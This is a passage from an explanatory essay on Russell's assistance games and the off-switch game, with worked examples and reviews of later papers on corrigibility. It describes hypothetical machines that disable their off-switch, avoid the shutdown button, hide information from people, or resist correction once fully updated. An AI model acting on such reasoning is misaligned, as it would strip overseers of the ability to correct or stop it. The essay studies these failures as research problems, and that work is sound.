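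This is a good answer to the worry about whose values to install, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection. They imagined a machine that could predict everything a person would do and still could not infer what she wanted. The robot watching the official has to distinguish his goals from the actions he takes to achieve them, and it cannot do that just by predicting his next bribe.

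Russell's target is complete preferences, but his machine never needs complete knowledge of them. He says "putting in values" is exactly the mistake to avoid, because values are so hard to get right and errors are potentially catastrophic. His machines keep predicting which life each person would prefer while treating the predictions as uncertain and incomplete. The ambitious value learner of 2018, by contrast, was supposed to find a function good enough to maximise. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a machine that has learned very little should mostly leave alone the features of the world whose value to people it does not know, but it can still help by giving people more options.

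The machine also has no objectives besides human preferences. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a podcast interview, Russell contrasts this with Isaac Asimov's fictional third law of robotics, which tells a robot to protect its own existence. He thinks that law is unnecessary because a machine that aims only to satisfy people's preferences will already protect itself when they need its help or would mind paying for repairs.

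### Everyday choices as evidence

Russell has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. He does not know which group he would join, but he thinks the question already has an answer. A machine that detected a person's strong genetic disposition to hate the taste would have more information about that person's durian preference than the person did.

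Choices about how to live are harder still. A careers adviser asks Alice, who is about to leave school, whether she would rather be a librarian or a coal miner. She doesn't know how much she would mind coal dust or book dust, how to make the best of either career, or whether the local mine has a future. Her answer will depend on these uncertainties as well as on what she wants. Russell concludes that choices between vaguely described options are evidence of preferences but should not define them. He therefore defines preferences over whole future lives, as in his thought experiment with the two films. With every detail filled in, Alice would no longer have to guess how either career would turn out.

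He acknowledges that nobody can run that comparison. He does insist that preferences have some link to choice, because he thinks a preference that affected no actual or hypothetical choice would probably not exist. But Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already assumes that the machine has data on every hypothetical choice, including which film Harriet would pick, and those choices are still consistent with her always picking the worse one.

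We can exclude that reading only by assuming that people choose correctly once they have seen both films in full. This is a very plausible normative assumption in Armstrong's sense, though Russell does not present it as one. It would settle what Harriet's preferences are, but Robbie would still need a model of how she makes mistakes, because he sees only her ordinary choices and has to infer from them what she would say after seeing the films.

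### Lee Sedol's losing moves

When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost his match to DeepMind's AlphaGo, he played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. Russell notes that AlphaGo could detect this in at least some cases. A machine that assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to infer that he wanted to lose. The sensible conclusion is that he wanted to win but could not calculate far enough ahead. To reach that conclusion, a machine has to know something about how Lee thinks. Russell argues that to handle human irrationality, machines must model human cognition in general.

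Everyone is in Lee's position, but the game is much harder. Russell estimates that in a lifetime a person makes about twenty trillion choices about how to move their muscles. To show that searching for the best sequence of choices would be hopeless, he imagines a computer as fast as physics allows, a billion trillion trillion times faster than any in existence. If it listed every possible sequence of English words, it would only reach sequences of eleven words after a year.

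He picks out two ways in which people depart from rationality that a machine would have to understand:

- People work inside a hierarchy of tasks and rarely consider anything outside the current one. While typing a sentence, Russell thinks about how to finish it and not about taking an online rap course or burning down his house for the insurance. Some of the options he ignores might be better than what he is doing, so a machine should not infer that he has considered and rejected them.
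- People act on emotion. If Harriet slaps her ten-year-old in a rage and regrets it at once, Robbie should usually put it down to anger and poor self-control, not sadism. Her anger can also be informative. If she is furious about unfinished homework, that may be because she wants her child to have a better life than she did.

Russell asks AI researchers, cognitive scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists to work on the problem together. They would need a model of how preferences generate behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner. The model could describe the brain at the level of "software" rather than neuron by neuron.

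Russell thinks machines can learn human preferences mainly because people already do something similar. Children learn the values of those around them with "a little bit of guidance from biology". He admits that children have an advantage, because a child can use her own mind as a stand-in for her mother's. She can reason that if she wanted something, she would act as her mother is acting, so her mother must want it. She does not need to know how either mind works. Machines cannot do this, and Russell does not expect them to have a complete model of human cognition soon. He suggests starting with the main ways people depart from rationality.

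Children are good evidence that some learners can infer preferences, which Armstrong and Mindermann never denied. The biological guidance Russell described sounds much like the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people must have. The remaining dispute is over how hard it would be to give a machine the equivalent. A child also learns fairly ordinary things about what her mother wants, whereas Christiano's doubts were about decisions as large as designing a city.

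The Lee Sedol case is also easier than most. The rules of Go settle who has won, so anyone who knows that Lee is trying to win can identify a fatal move by analysing the board. The moves alone are also consistent with a player who wants to lose and is very bad at it. People reject that reading because they know that players in championship matches want to win. Most of life has no agreed score, so it is much harder to say which of someone's choices were mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans's smoker, who would refuse a treatment that always worked, is a better test of the method.

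Russell acknowledges that much work remains. He compares the assumption that humans are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, which is false but gives useful answers when the real beam bends only slightly. He adds that the assumption is probably much less accurate for humans, because people are nowhere near rational. Some of his results still hold when people act somewhat randomly, but he calls it "far from clear" what happens when the complexities of real people are included.

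Russell would eventually like a theorem about machines built from specified components and trained in a specified way. It would state that such a machine is very likely to do almost as much good for people as any machine with the same computing power and physical abilities could, and that this holds however intelligent the components become. He writes that researchers are a long way from proving anything of the kind for intelligent machines in the real world, and that the phrase "provably beneficial" is an aspiration. That aspiration also depends on people having roughly coherent and fairly stable preferences about the future, which he lists among the assumptions without which "we might as well go home".

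So the book contains a research programme for dealing with irrationality, but no proof that it can succeed. Russell also does not reply directly to the identifiability theorem in the book. His notes to the chapters on provably beneficial machines and on human complications do not cite Armstrong and Mindermann. They mention Armstrong only for an example of a misguided goal, in which robots keep people in coffins on heroin drips. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* does not cite the theorem either, although Russell lists imperfectly rational humans there among the cases to which researchers have extended assistance games.

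We can still infer an answer from what Russell wrote. A science of how people plan could supply much of the information about their preferences that behaviour alone cannot, although psychologists would need some normative assumptions of their own to build it.

### What his colleagues made of the target

Russell's research centre, CHAI, continued to describe its work in the terms of his book *Human Compatible*. In its April 2022 progress report, CHAI (2022) said it aimed to reorient AI research and devoted a section to promoting "the new model", Russell's name for machines that are uncertain about their objectives. In May 2023, Russell and his staff still gave "provably beneficial systems" as their aim in *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023). An updated edition of the book came out in the UK that September, according to CHAI. But "provably beneficial" is a looser aim than complete preferences,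 and researchers close to the centre disagreed about what assistance games were for.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper and one of Russell's doctoral students, told Daniel Filan in a 2021 interview that assistance games were mainly a tool for analysis. Researchers can use them to describe a situation where a machine has to learn what people want, and to study how it can go wrong. He saw practical benefits in building the idea into existing systems, but he did not think this alone would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, because methods for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for machines that powerful.

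Filan asked whether the model was meant for learning one task, such as designing a good computer processor, or for learning everything a person cares about. Hadfield-Menell said both. He thought the difference lay mainly in what the machine can do and where it will be used. A machine that can only design circuits gains nothing from learning most of Harriet's preferences, so it should learn the few that matter for processors. If it might act almost anywhere, it does better to reduce its uncertainty about all her preferences. He also warned that tasks are often less narrow than they look, since even a processor's design might need to account for the environmental harm of mining cryptocurrency with it.

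This removes part of the disagreement between narrow and ambitious value learning. A designer can define the machine's objective by a person's complete preferences, and the machine needs to learn only as much about them as its circumstances require. Robbie, for example, only needed to know which of three ranges Harriet's paperclip value fell in. This approach works only if the machine's prior includes whatever its actions turn out to affect.

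Hadfield-Menell was less comfortable with the hidden parameter θ when it has to represent everything. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, a fixed description of what people would really want overall, then its connection to behaviour might be "incredibly complicated", and it is no longer reasonable to assume that the person knows θ at the start. If θ is how someone feels from day to day, the usual models of behaviour become more believable, but θ no longer stays fixed. This comes close to conceding the critics' point, because the human model gets harder to write as the preferences get more complete.

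He also thought that people could never tell a machine everything they want, because they would have to say what it should do in every possible situation, and they cannot imagine most of them. In theory a person could put any amount of information about her preferences into an agreed code, but if the machine decoded it even slightly wrongly, it might do the opposite of what she wanted. Ordinary behaviour conveys less information, but learning from it is safer because it assumes only that people can more or less do what they like. He concluded that the less machines know about people's goals, the more they should limit how quickly they change the world.

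*Our take on CHAI's research agenda in under 1500 words*, which Alex Flint wrote after attending the centre's annual workshop, hardly mentions complete preferences. Flint was struck by the flow of information while the machine is running, which Russell also stresses. The person could give feedback as the machine works, answer its questions, or let it watch. Flint treated a fixed objective as the special case of an assistance game in which all the information arrives at the beginning, and thought the researchers' task was to find the patterns of interaction that teach a machine fastest.

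In the discussion that followed, Flint worried that researchers use the idea of an agent both in their own understanding of the machine and in the machine's model of a human being. They can revise their own understanding at any time, but the machine can revise its model only if they have built in a way to do so. A reader wanted to know exactly how such a machine would misbehave before worrying about it, and suggested that helping something only makes sense if it has goals. Flint replied that one can help a tree by watering it. Both thought the framework might be extended to things that are not agents in the usual sense.

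Rohin Shah disagreed with Russell mainly about how people would come to build powerful AI. Russell expected it to require several conceptual breakthroughs, for example in language and common sense, while Shah thought learning alone might be enough. In that case, choosing the right objective would not be sufficient even with one person and one machine, because a trained system can end up pursuing something other than what its training rewarded. Researchers call this the inner alignment problem, and Shah thought it would probably not arise if AI developed as Russell expected.

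Shah has since defended assistance games against critics who think they achieve very little. One critic argued that 99% of the problem lies in the rule for updating beliefs about what people value, and that the formalism puts this rule in a small box that everyone then ignores. Shah more or less agreed about the 99%, but compared the model to the rocket equation, which would be exciting to discover even though nearly all the work of getting to the Moon would remain. He said that if he shared Russell's expectations about AI and had to choose an existing agenda, he would choose this one. He saw about a 50% chance that one particular objection would make a serious attempt fail, and thought the attempt would obviously be worth making if there were no other objections.

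## Does uncertainty about preferences make a machine defer to people?

Russell expects an uncertain machine to let people switch it off. This is surprising because almost any goal seems to give a machine a reason to keep running. As he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined his expectation in a nearly minimal model. They proved that the machine does best to leave the decision to a person if that person decides rationally. Their model also assumes that the game ends after one decision and that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Later researchers have dropped these assumptions one at a time, and the result changes each time.

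### The game and its proof

Robbie is considering an action on Harriet's behalf. Let U be its value to her, on a scale where doing nothing counts as 0. Harriet knows U, while Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. Robbie moves first. He can act at once, which covers any way of getting round his off-switch, or he can switch himself off. He can also tell Harriet what he proposes and wait for her answer. Robbie and Harriet receive the same payoff:

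| Robbie | Harriet | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| acts at once | has no say | U |
| switches himself off | has no say | 0 |
| waits | lets him go ahead | U |
| waits | switches him off | 0 |

A rational Harriet lets Robbie go ahead when U is positive and switches him off when it is negative. Waiting for her decision therefore yields the larger of U and 0, which has an expected value of E[max(U, 0)]. Acting without waiting has an expected value of E[U], and switching himself off yields 0. Because max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is never worse on average than either alternative, and it is strictly better than both whenever Robbie thinks U might be either positive or negative.

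Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard theorem that free information never hurts a single decision-maker. Before Robbie acts, he learns from Harriet's answer whether U is positive. The argument holds even if he is already almost certain that the action is good.

Robbie has a reason to keep the switch only because Harriet's use of it depends on what she wants. If lightning were equally likely to switch him off whatever the value of U, waiting would give him some fraction of E[U], and he could do at least as well by acting or by switching himself off.

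### Booking the hotel

Russell gives a numerical example in *Human Compatible*. Robbie, Harriet's personal assistant, is deciding whether to book her an expensive hotel. He doesn't know how she feels about the price, and considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely for the booking's value to her. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60% chance that she wants the hotel, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, in which case the value is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking at once because she can prevent the bad bookings, which have a 40% chance of occurring and an average value of −20.

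These figures assume that Harriet never makes a mistake. Russell does not calculate the effect of mistakes, but his example can be extended to include them. Suppose she decides wrongly with probability e, regardless of how much the hotel is worth to her. On average, she then loses a fraction e of the 18 she could have gained and suffers a fraction e of the loss of 8 she could have prevented. Asking is therefore worth 18(1 − e) − 8e, or 18 − 26e. This is more than 10 when e is below 8/26, so Robbie should ask Harriet only if she is wrong less than about 31% of the time.

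Now suppose Robbie learns more about her tastes, and his range narrows while its average stays at 10. The same calculation gives:

| Possible values of the hotel | Booking at once | Asking a Harriet who never errs | Error rate above which Robbie should not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18.0 | 31% |
| −20 to +40 | 10 | 13.3 | 20% |
| −5 to +25 | 10 | 10.4 | 4% |
| 0 to +20 | 10 | 10.0 | 0% |

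Harriet is as reliable in the last row as in the first, but Robbie has less to gain from her judgement, so it takes fewer mistakes to outweigh the gain. If he knows that the hotel is worth something to her, any chance that she will make a mistake is enough to make him book it without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a machine that is certain of U should wait only if the person is perfectly rational.

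Let G be the average gain from good outcomes multiplied by their probability, and L the average loss from bad outcomes multiplied by theirs. In the original hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8. Asking is the best option as long as the person's error rate, e, is below the smaller of G and L divided by G + L. This limit is highest, at one half, when G and L are equal, so a machine with no idea whether an action is good or bad should consult anyone who is right more than half the time.

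### Which mistakes matter

A constant error rate is crude, because people are more likely to notice that a hotel is terrible than that it is slightly worse than booking nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use Boltzmann rationality. With two options, Harriet approves an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), so she is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake.

In the hotel example, if β is 0.1, Harriet makes the wrong decision about 14% of the time. Asking her is worth 16.5, compared with 14.4 if she made the same number of mistakes at random. But even these milder errors matter once Robbie has learned more. If he has narrowed the range to −5 to +25, asking Harriet with the same β is worth only 8.4, and he should book the hotel at once.

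When Robbie's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much better waiting is than his best alternative:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π′(U) is how fast Harriet's probability of approving rises as U rises, and C is the event that she overrules what Robbie would have done by himself. The first term is the benefit that comes from her interventions depending on U, and the second is the average loss they would cause if they were unrelated to U. Waiting is best when the benefit is larger than the loss, so Robbie needs both enough uncertainty and a Harriet whose choices depend strongly enough on what she wants.

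It isn't always bad for a machine to stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler has little idea whether the car is driving well, so they think it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. The problem is that, by the same calculation, a machine that is confident enough would also stop deferring to a competent adult.

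Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of normal beliefs and Boltzmann errors. They allowed any belief about U and any pattern of mistakes, and represented an erring person as a rational one who sometimes has the opposite preferences. With only two options, choosing wrongly is the same as choosing rightly for someone who wants the reverse. They found that Robbie's best action depends on just five numbers:

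- the probability that the action is good;
- its average value if it is good;
- its average value if it is bad;
- the probability that Harriet decides correctly when it is good;
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad.

(The formula in their main theorem contains a slip in its last term, but their proof has the correct version.)

Their result separates two kinds of mistake in the hotel example. If Harriet wrongly refuses good hotels with probability a and wrongly approves bad ones with probability b, asking her is worth 18(1 − a) − 8b. If she approves everything, a = 0 and b = 1, so asking her is worth 10, the same as booking at once, because she never prevents a bad booking. If she refuses every bad hotel and 45% of the good ones, asking her is worth only 9.9, so Robbie should book without asking. In this example, an overcautious supervisor gives a machine more reason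 to avoid oversight than a careless one does.

### After the first decision

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested whether designers could preserve deference by making a machine more uncertain than its evidence justifies. In their version of the game, a designer builds a robot for customers with different tastes, and each customer gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. Extra uncertainty made the robot more inclined to wait. But the robot was most useful to its customers when it was exactly as uncertain as Bayes' rule prescribed, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a machine will be difficult to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell said researchers should put substantial resources into methods for estimating uncertainty, particularly about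 what people value.

Rohin Shah raised a different problem, that the game ends as soon as Harriet decides. In reality, a machine that is switched off loses later opportunities to learn and help. Shah describes a plan that might then be better than waiting. Robbie disables the switch, does something he is fairly sure is safe, such as nothing, and watches Harriet until he understands why she wanted him off. He can then do something useful, whereas a robot that has been switched off gets a payoff of 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note a related limitation, that Harriet's decision is Robbie's only source of information about U in their game. If he had other sources, he might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

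Shah did not think this plan was obviously bad, since Robbie does nothing until he has worked out how to help. Shah expected really bad outcomes only if Robbie became confident in the wrong preferences. If Harriet could tell Robbie to stay on, do nothing and watch, and she was rational and had all the relevant facts, she would do so whenever that was best for her. Robbie would then have no reason to disable the switch. He gains from disabling it only if she lacks that option or if he expects her to choose badly. So a longer game does not necessarily remove the incentive to defer, but it makes the incentive depend on Harriet's judgement about Robbie's whole future rather than about one booking.

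Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens as a machine learns over many rounds. In each round Harriet orders an action, and Robbie decides whether to carry it out. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features, and only Harriet knows the weights. She makes Boltzmann errors, so her orders are evidence about the weights but are not always best for her. The rounds are independent, so Robbie never has to give up anything now to learn something for later.

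Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if Harriet is perfectly rational. If she isn't, Robbie can do better for her by estimating the weights and choosing the action that scores highest, even if that sometimes means disobeying. As his estimate approaches the truth, he comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones. The more mistakes Harriet makes, the longer Robbie takes to learn from her, but the more she eventually gains from his disobedience. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot's obedience fell steadily while its advantage over a fully obedient robot grew.

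As in the hotel table, but now over time, the robot defers less because it is doing its job well. A robot that never disobeys can never do better than the person giving the orders. But the benefit of disobeying depends on the robot having considered everything Harriet cares about. When Milli and colleagues left out some of the features that determined her rewards, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. When they added irrelevant features, it became more obedient and still learned to do better than her orders. They therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

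They also propose a way for a robot to notice that features are missing. Their robot estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make Harriet's orders most probable. After a single order, these will be weights that make that order the right one, if any such weights exist, so the robot should almost always agree with the first order it receives. In their test, the robot obeyed for ten rounds and checked how often it would have agreed with each order if that order had been the first. If it disagreed too often, it concluded that its model was probably wrong and went on obeying. This robot did better than the original one when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

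### When Harriet knows less than Robbie

In the off-switch game, Harriet knows the value of whatever Robbie proposes, but a capable machine may know many things that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps Harriet perfectly rational and gives each player private information.

In their main example, Harriet wants Robbie to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has obtained some code for the job, written either for the old version or for the new one, and only he knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

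| Harriet's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| 2.0 | −1 (the files remain) | +5 |

If Robbie always asks before running the code, Harriet can't infer from his question which code he has. The code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on average on version 2.0, so she approves. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

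They can do better if Robbie runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Harriet then knows the code is new whenever he asks, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, and it requires Robbie to bypass her half the time even though they want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

The problem would disappear if Robbie could tell her which code he had. She could then make the right decision in all four cases, for an average of 2, and he could always ask. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the person already has all the relevant information that the machine has, or the machine can pass it on, the machine can always defer without losing anything. The original off-switch game is a special case of this. If instead the machine has all the relevant information that the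 person has, it never needs to defer.

Between these extremes, more information can reduce deference. In a variant of the example with three versions of the operating system, Robbie always asks when Harriet can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, he asks about only one of the two kinds of code, and their average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting Robbie send messages can also reduce deference if there are too few possible messages to describe everything he sees. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message makes a machine that always defers almost never do so.

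In all these cases, bypassing Harriet gets her more of what the payoffs measure, so one could argue that nothing has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff function may be only the nearest available approximation to what she wants. This matters a great deal for Russell's programme, because if the machine had Harriet's complete preferences, she should be glad that it bypassed her. If it has only an approximation, she needs the switch for the cases where the approximation is poor, and the mathematics gives the machine no reason to leave her the switch in those cases in particular.

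Their examples show what can happen but not how often it would happen in practice. They also assume that asking has no drawback, and they credit Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave with showing that the original result depends on this assumption. In the hotel example, if being interrupted made Harriet worse off by 1, Robbie would still ask when the range was −40 to +60, where asking gains 8, but not when it was −5 to +25, where asking gains only 0.4.

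### Controlling what Harriet sees

Even a machine that leaves every decision to Harriet may influence what she knows when she decides. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether a machine that shares a person's goals would ever hide information from her. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and rewards but left her better informed. They found three reasons why a helpful machine might interfere.

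One reason for a machine to hide information from a person is to pass on what it knows. In one example, Harriet asks her computer which versions of a software package she can install, and only Robbie, the machine assisting her, knows which ones will work with her other software. If Robbie can't speak to her but can remove entries from the list, his best strategy is to hide the versions that won't work, so that she can choose any of the rest. If he can tell her which versions work, he doesn't need to hide any, but Emmons and colleagues doubt that this always solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

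Another reason is to find out what she wants. Suppose Harriet is choosing between two computers of the same type, and Robbie will later have to choose between different types for her. He would learn nothing from her choice about which type she prefers. If he makes one of the computers look like the other type, she reveals her preference without knowing it. This incentive disappears if she can tell him her preferences directly or if she plays the game optimally, but playing optimally would require her to ignore which computer she likes better and use her choice as a coded message.

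The remaining reason for Robbie to withhold information is to protect Harriet from her own mistakes. Suppose Harriet is choosing between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. Robbie can show her a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. With the summary, she compares an expected value of 4 with 0. If she makes Boltzmann errors with β = 1, she gets 3.93 on average. With the manual, she compares 1 with 0 half the time, and often picks the wrong setting because the difference is small. This lowers her average to 3.86, so Robbie shows her the summary.

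This last incentive comes from the human model. Harriet does better in this calculation only because the Boltzmann formula makes small differences hard for her to act on. Real people may well find summaries easier to use, but a machine that relied on the formula would withhold information even from people who didn't make this kind of mistake.

Emmons and colleagues call this behaviour interference rather than deception, because Harriet can still form accurate beliefs if she knows Robbie's strategy. If she knows that he hides only the versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. They prove that some optimal pair of strategies never leaves her less informed when her knowledge of his strategy is taken into account. But people using a real assistant often won't know its strategy.

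They also simulated a game in which a person chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two random numbers, of which the person can see only one. The assistant can see the other number for some of the products, and can hide products from the person. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, which in effect made the choice for her. When she chose more reliably, it did better by hiding fewer, because hiding a product also wasted what she knew about it. The assistant had no reason to hide anything unless it had private information, and having more gave it reason to hide more products.

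### Corrections that do not get through

A machine can also fail to respond to correction without bypassing anyone. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) study a person, Harriet, and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) Two blocks are already in place, and each player will add one more. Harriet wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top.

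A standard IRL robot assumes that Harriet acts as if she were alone. If she wants the wide shape, she has to place her block at the side. If she wants the tall one, both positions are equally good, so the robot expects her to choose the side half the time. A block at the side is therefore only modest evidence for the wide shape. If the robot initially gave the wide shape a 25% probability, it raises this to 40%. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its own block on top. If Harriet places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it.

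So if the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the tall shape, Harriet can't get the wide one whatever she does. Making her more rational doesn't help, because a perfectly rational person who ignored the robot would still be equally happy with either position for the tall shape. The robot builds the wrong shape even though it is uncertain, shares her goal, and updates correctly given its assumptions.

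Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that Harriet is thinking about how it will respond. If she wanted the tall shape, she would put her block on top, because a block at the side might make a standard robot add another one there. So if she puts it at the side, she must want the wide shape. With a perfectly rational Harriet, the robot becomes certain of this after one move, whatever it believed beforehand. The original assistance game was meant to allow this kind of teaching, and the robot can work out its response without the heavy computation that assistance games usually require.

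The method depends on both players arriving at the same code, which was also a weakness of the paperclip game. Here the players have a natural starting point, since both can work out what a person acting alone would do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot is easier to steer even if its assumptions about Harriet are wrong, because it responds more strongly to what she does. They tested it only in a simulation with two possible shapes.

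They prove that their solution is optimal for games they call action-separable. In these games, every possible goal has at least one action that signals it unambiguously and carries no penalty, so there must be at least as many actions as goals. This is easy to arrange when the goals are two shapes made of blocks, but no single action could identify Harriet's complete preferences.

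## What happens when the machine's assumptions about people are wrong?

The proof that an uncertain machine should wait for Harriet's decision assumes that Robbie starts with sound beliefs about her. His prior must give some probability to her real preferences, and his human model must correctly describe how she acts on them. Two well-known criticisms of the proof concern what he does when these beliefs are unsound. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, made one, and Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, made the other.

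### Nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky set out his criticism in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference website Arbital. He accepts that uncertainty can give a machine a reason to shut down. Suppose it believes that the right utility function is one of three, all equally likely, and that people know which. It starts acting on the first, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that the first was wrong, which leaves two. If those two conflict badly, the machine may do best to shut down and let people pursue the right one, even if they are much less capable than it is.

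Yudkowsky states this as an inequality. Suppose, for example, that the machine would achieve 100 by pursuing the right function and 0 by pursuing the wrong one. A compromise would achieve 40 either way, and people on their own would achieve 60.

| Plan | Expected value to the machine |
|---|---|
| pursue one of the two remaining functions | 50 |
| pursue a compromise between them | 40 |
| shut down and leave it to people | 60 |
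| avoid shutdown, find out which function is right, then pursue it | nearly 100 |

The last plan comes out best, and it is a more general form of Shah's plan, in which Robbie disables his off switch and watches Harriet. Once the machine has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer, which Yudkowsky calls the problem of fully updated deference. The machine may resist long before then. If it can foresee that it will know enough later, it already has a reason to keep its programmers away from the shutdown button and to stop them changing how it learns, because a new learning rule might lead it to a different utility function.

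Making the machine believe that it can never find out which function is right might block the last plan, but Yudkowsky argues that it would also remove the machine's reason to defer. Shutting down is worthwhile only if people will act differently depending on which function is right, and in that case the machine can find out by watching them. The machine averages over any uncertainty that no observation could remove, and the average is a fixed objective like any other.

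None of this harms people if the right function is among the three, since they get nearly 100 instead of 60. Yudkowsky agrees that a prior which reliably led to people's true values would solve the main problem, because designers could then let the machine learn and improve as fast as it could. He also thinks such a prior would probably be much simpler than a full description of those values. But he wrote that, as of 2017, critics had immediately rejected every formal proposal for one.

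People want an off-switch in case the machine's prior about them is wrong. To defer in that case, the machine would have to believe that its conclusions will be worse than people's even after it has considered all the evidence, including the evidence that they want to shut it down. Yudkowsky thought designing such a machine might need a new idea, because an ordinary learner updates on such evidence and then trusts the result.

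### A misplaced minus sign

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a similar failure caused by a programming mistake. In his basic game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person recommends an action and the robot decides. Nine times out of ten, the robot has the correct formula. Otherwise the formula has a sign error, 2 + 52θ, and the robot believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

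The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and its probabilities for θ are correct, but by its formula the risky action is better than the safe one whatever θ is. It therefore takes the risky action regardless of the advice. The fault coincides with θ = 1 in 5% of games, and the loss of 50 in those games lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Since no game has a payoff above 2, the person loses at least 1.05 on average. An off-switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because by the same formula carrying on is better.

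Carey then tried several repairs:

| Repair | What the faulty robot does when ordered to shut down | Can the person come out ahead on average? |
|---|---|---|
| hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order | shuts down | yes |
| the same, but the robot can avoid the situations where the order works | avoids them | no |
| add a large reward for shutting down | shuts down, but so does the correct robot | no, the payoff is 0 |
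| pay the robot for shutting down what it expected from carrying on, when avoiding the button costs it a little | shuts down | yes |
| the same, when avoiding the button gains it a little | avoids the button | no |

With the first repair, the person can recommend the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot does something else. The correct robot earns 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. The last two rows differ only by a trivial loss or gain. Carey thought a gain was as realistic as a loss, since a robot might find another use for the parts of its off-switch.

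The earlier theorems assume that the robot has the correct beliefs about θ and the correct formula, so they do not cover these games. Carey also found a gap in a test proposed by Milli and colleagues, which has a robot obey for a while and check whether its model predicts the orders it receives. He imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it treats them as the same action. Whenever the person chooses the good one, the robot records a successful prediction. It passes the test perfectly, starts acting by itself, and performs the bad action every time, which means that it never shuts down if shutting down is the good action.

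Carey concluded that an off-switch should not depend on a flawless prior, reward formula and list of actions, since its purpose is to work when everything else has failed. He wanted a small, simple module, ideally with formally verified code, that could override the rest of the machine and that the machine would have no incentive to remove. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system within the CIRL framework. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, accepts his point that badly specified uncertainty can make a machine resist correction.

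A later design, from *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), separates deference from the machine's beliefs about what people want. It replaces the single reward with five objectives, in order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact, and the task itself. The objectives are weighted so that no gain on a lower one can outweigh a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such a machine is corrigible in one round of the partially observable off-switch game. The design is closer to Carey's module than to Russell's proposal.

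### Certain and right, or certain and wrong

In *Human Compatible*, Russell asks whether Robbie will eventually stop deferring to Harriet as he learns more about her, and replies that there are two possible answers, "yes and yes".

Robbie's growing certainty is harmless if his prior gives some probability, however small, to Harriet's actual preferences. As he becomes more certain, he is also right more often. If she values paperclips at 12 cents and staples at 88, he eventually learns this. Once he has, she no longer cares whether he defers, because he always does what she would have done.

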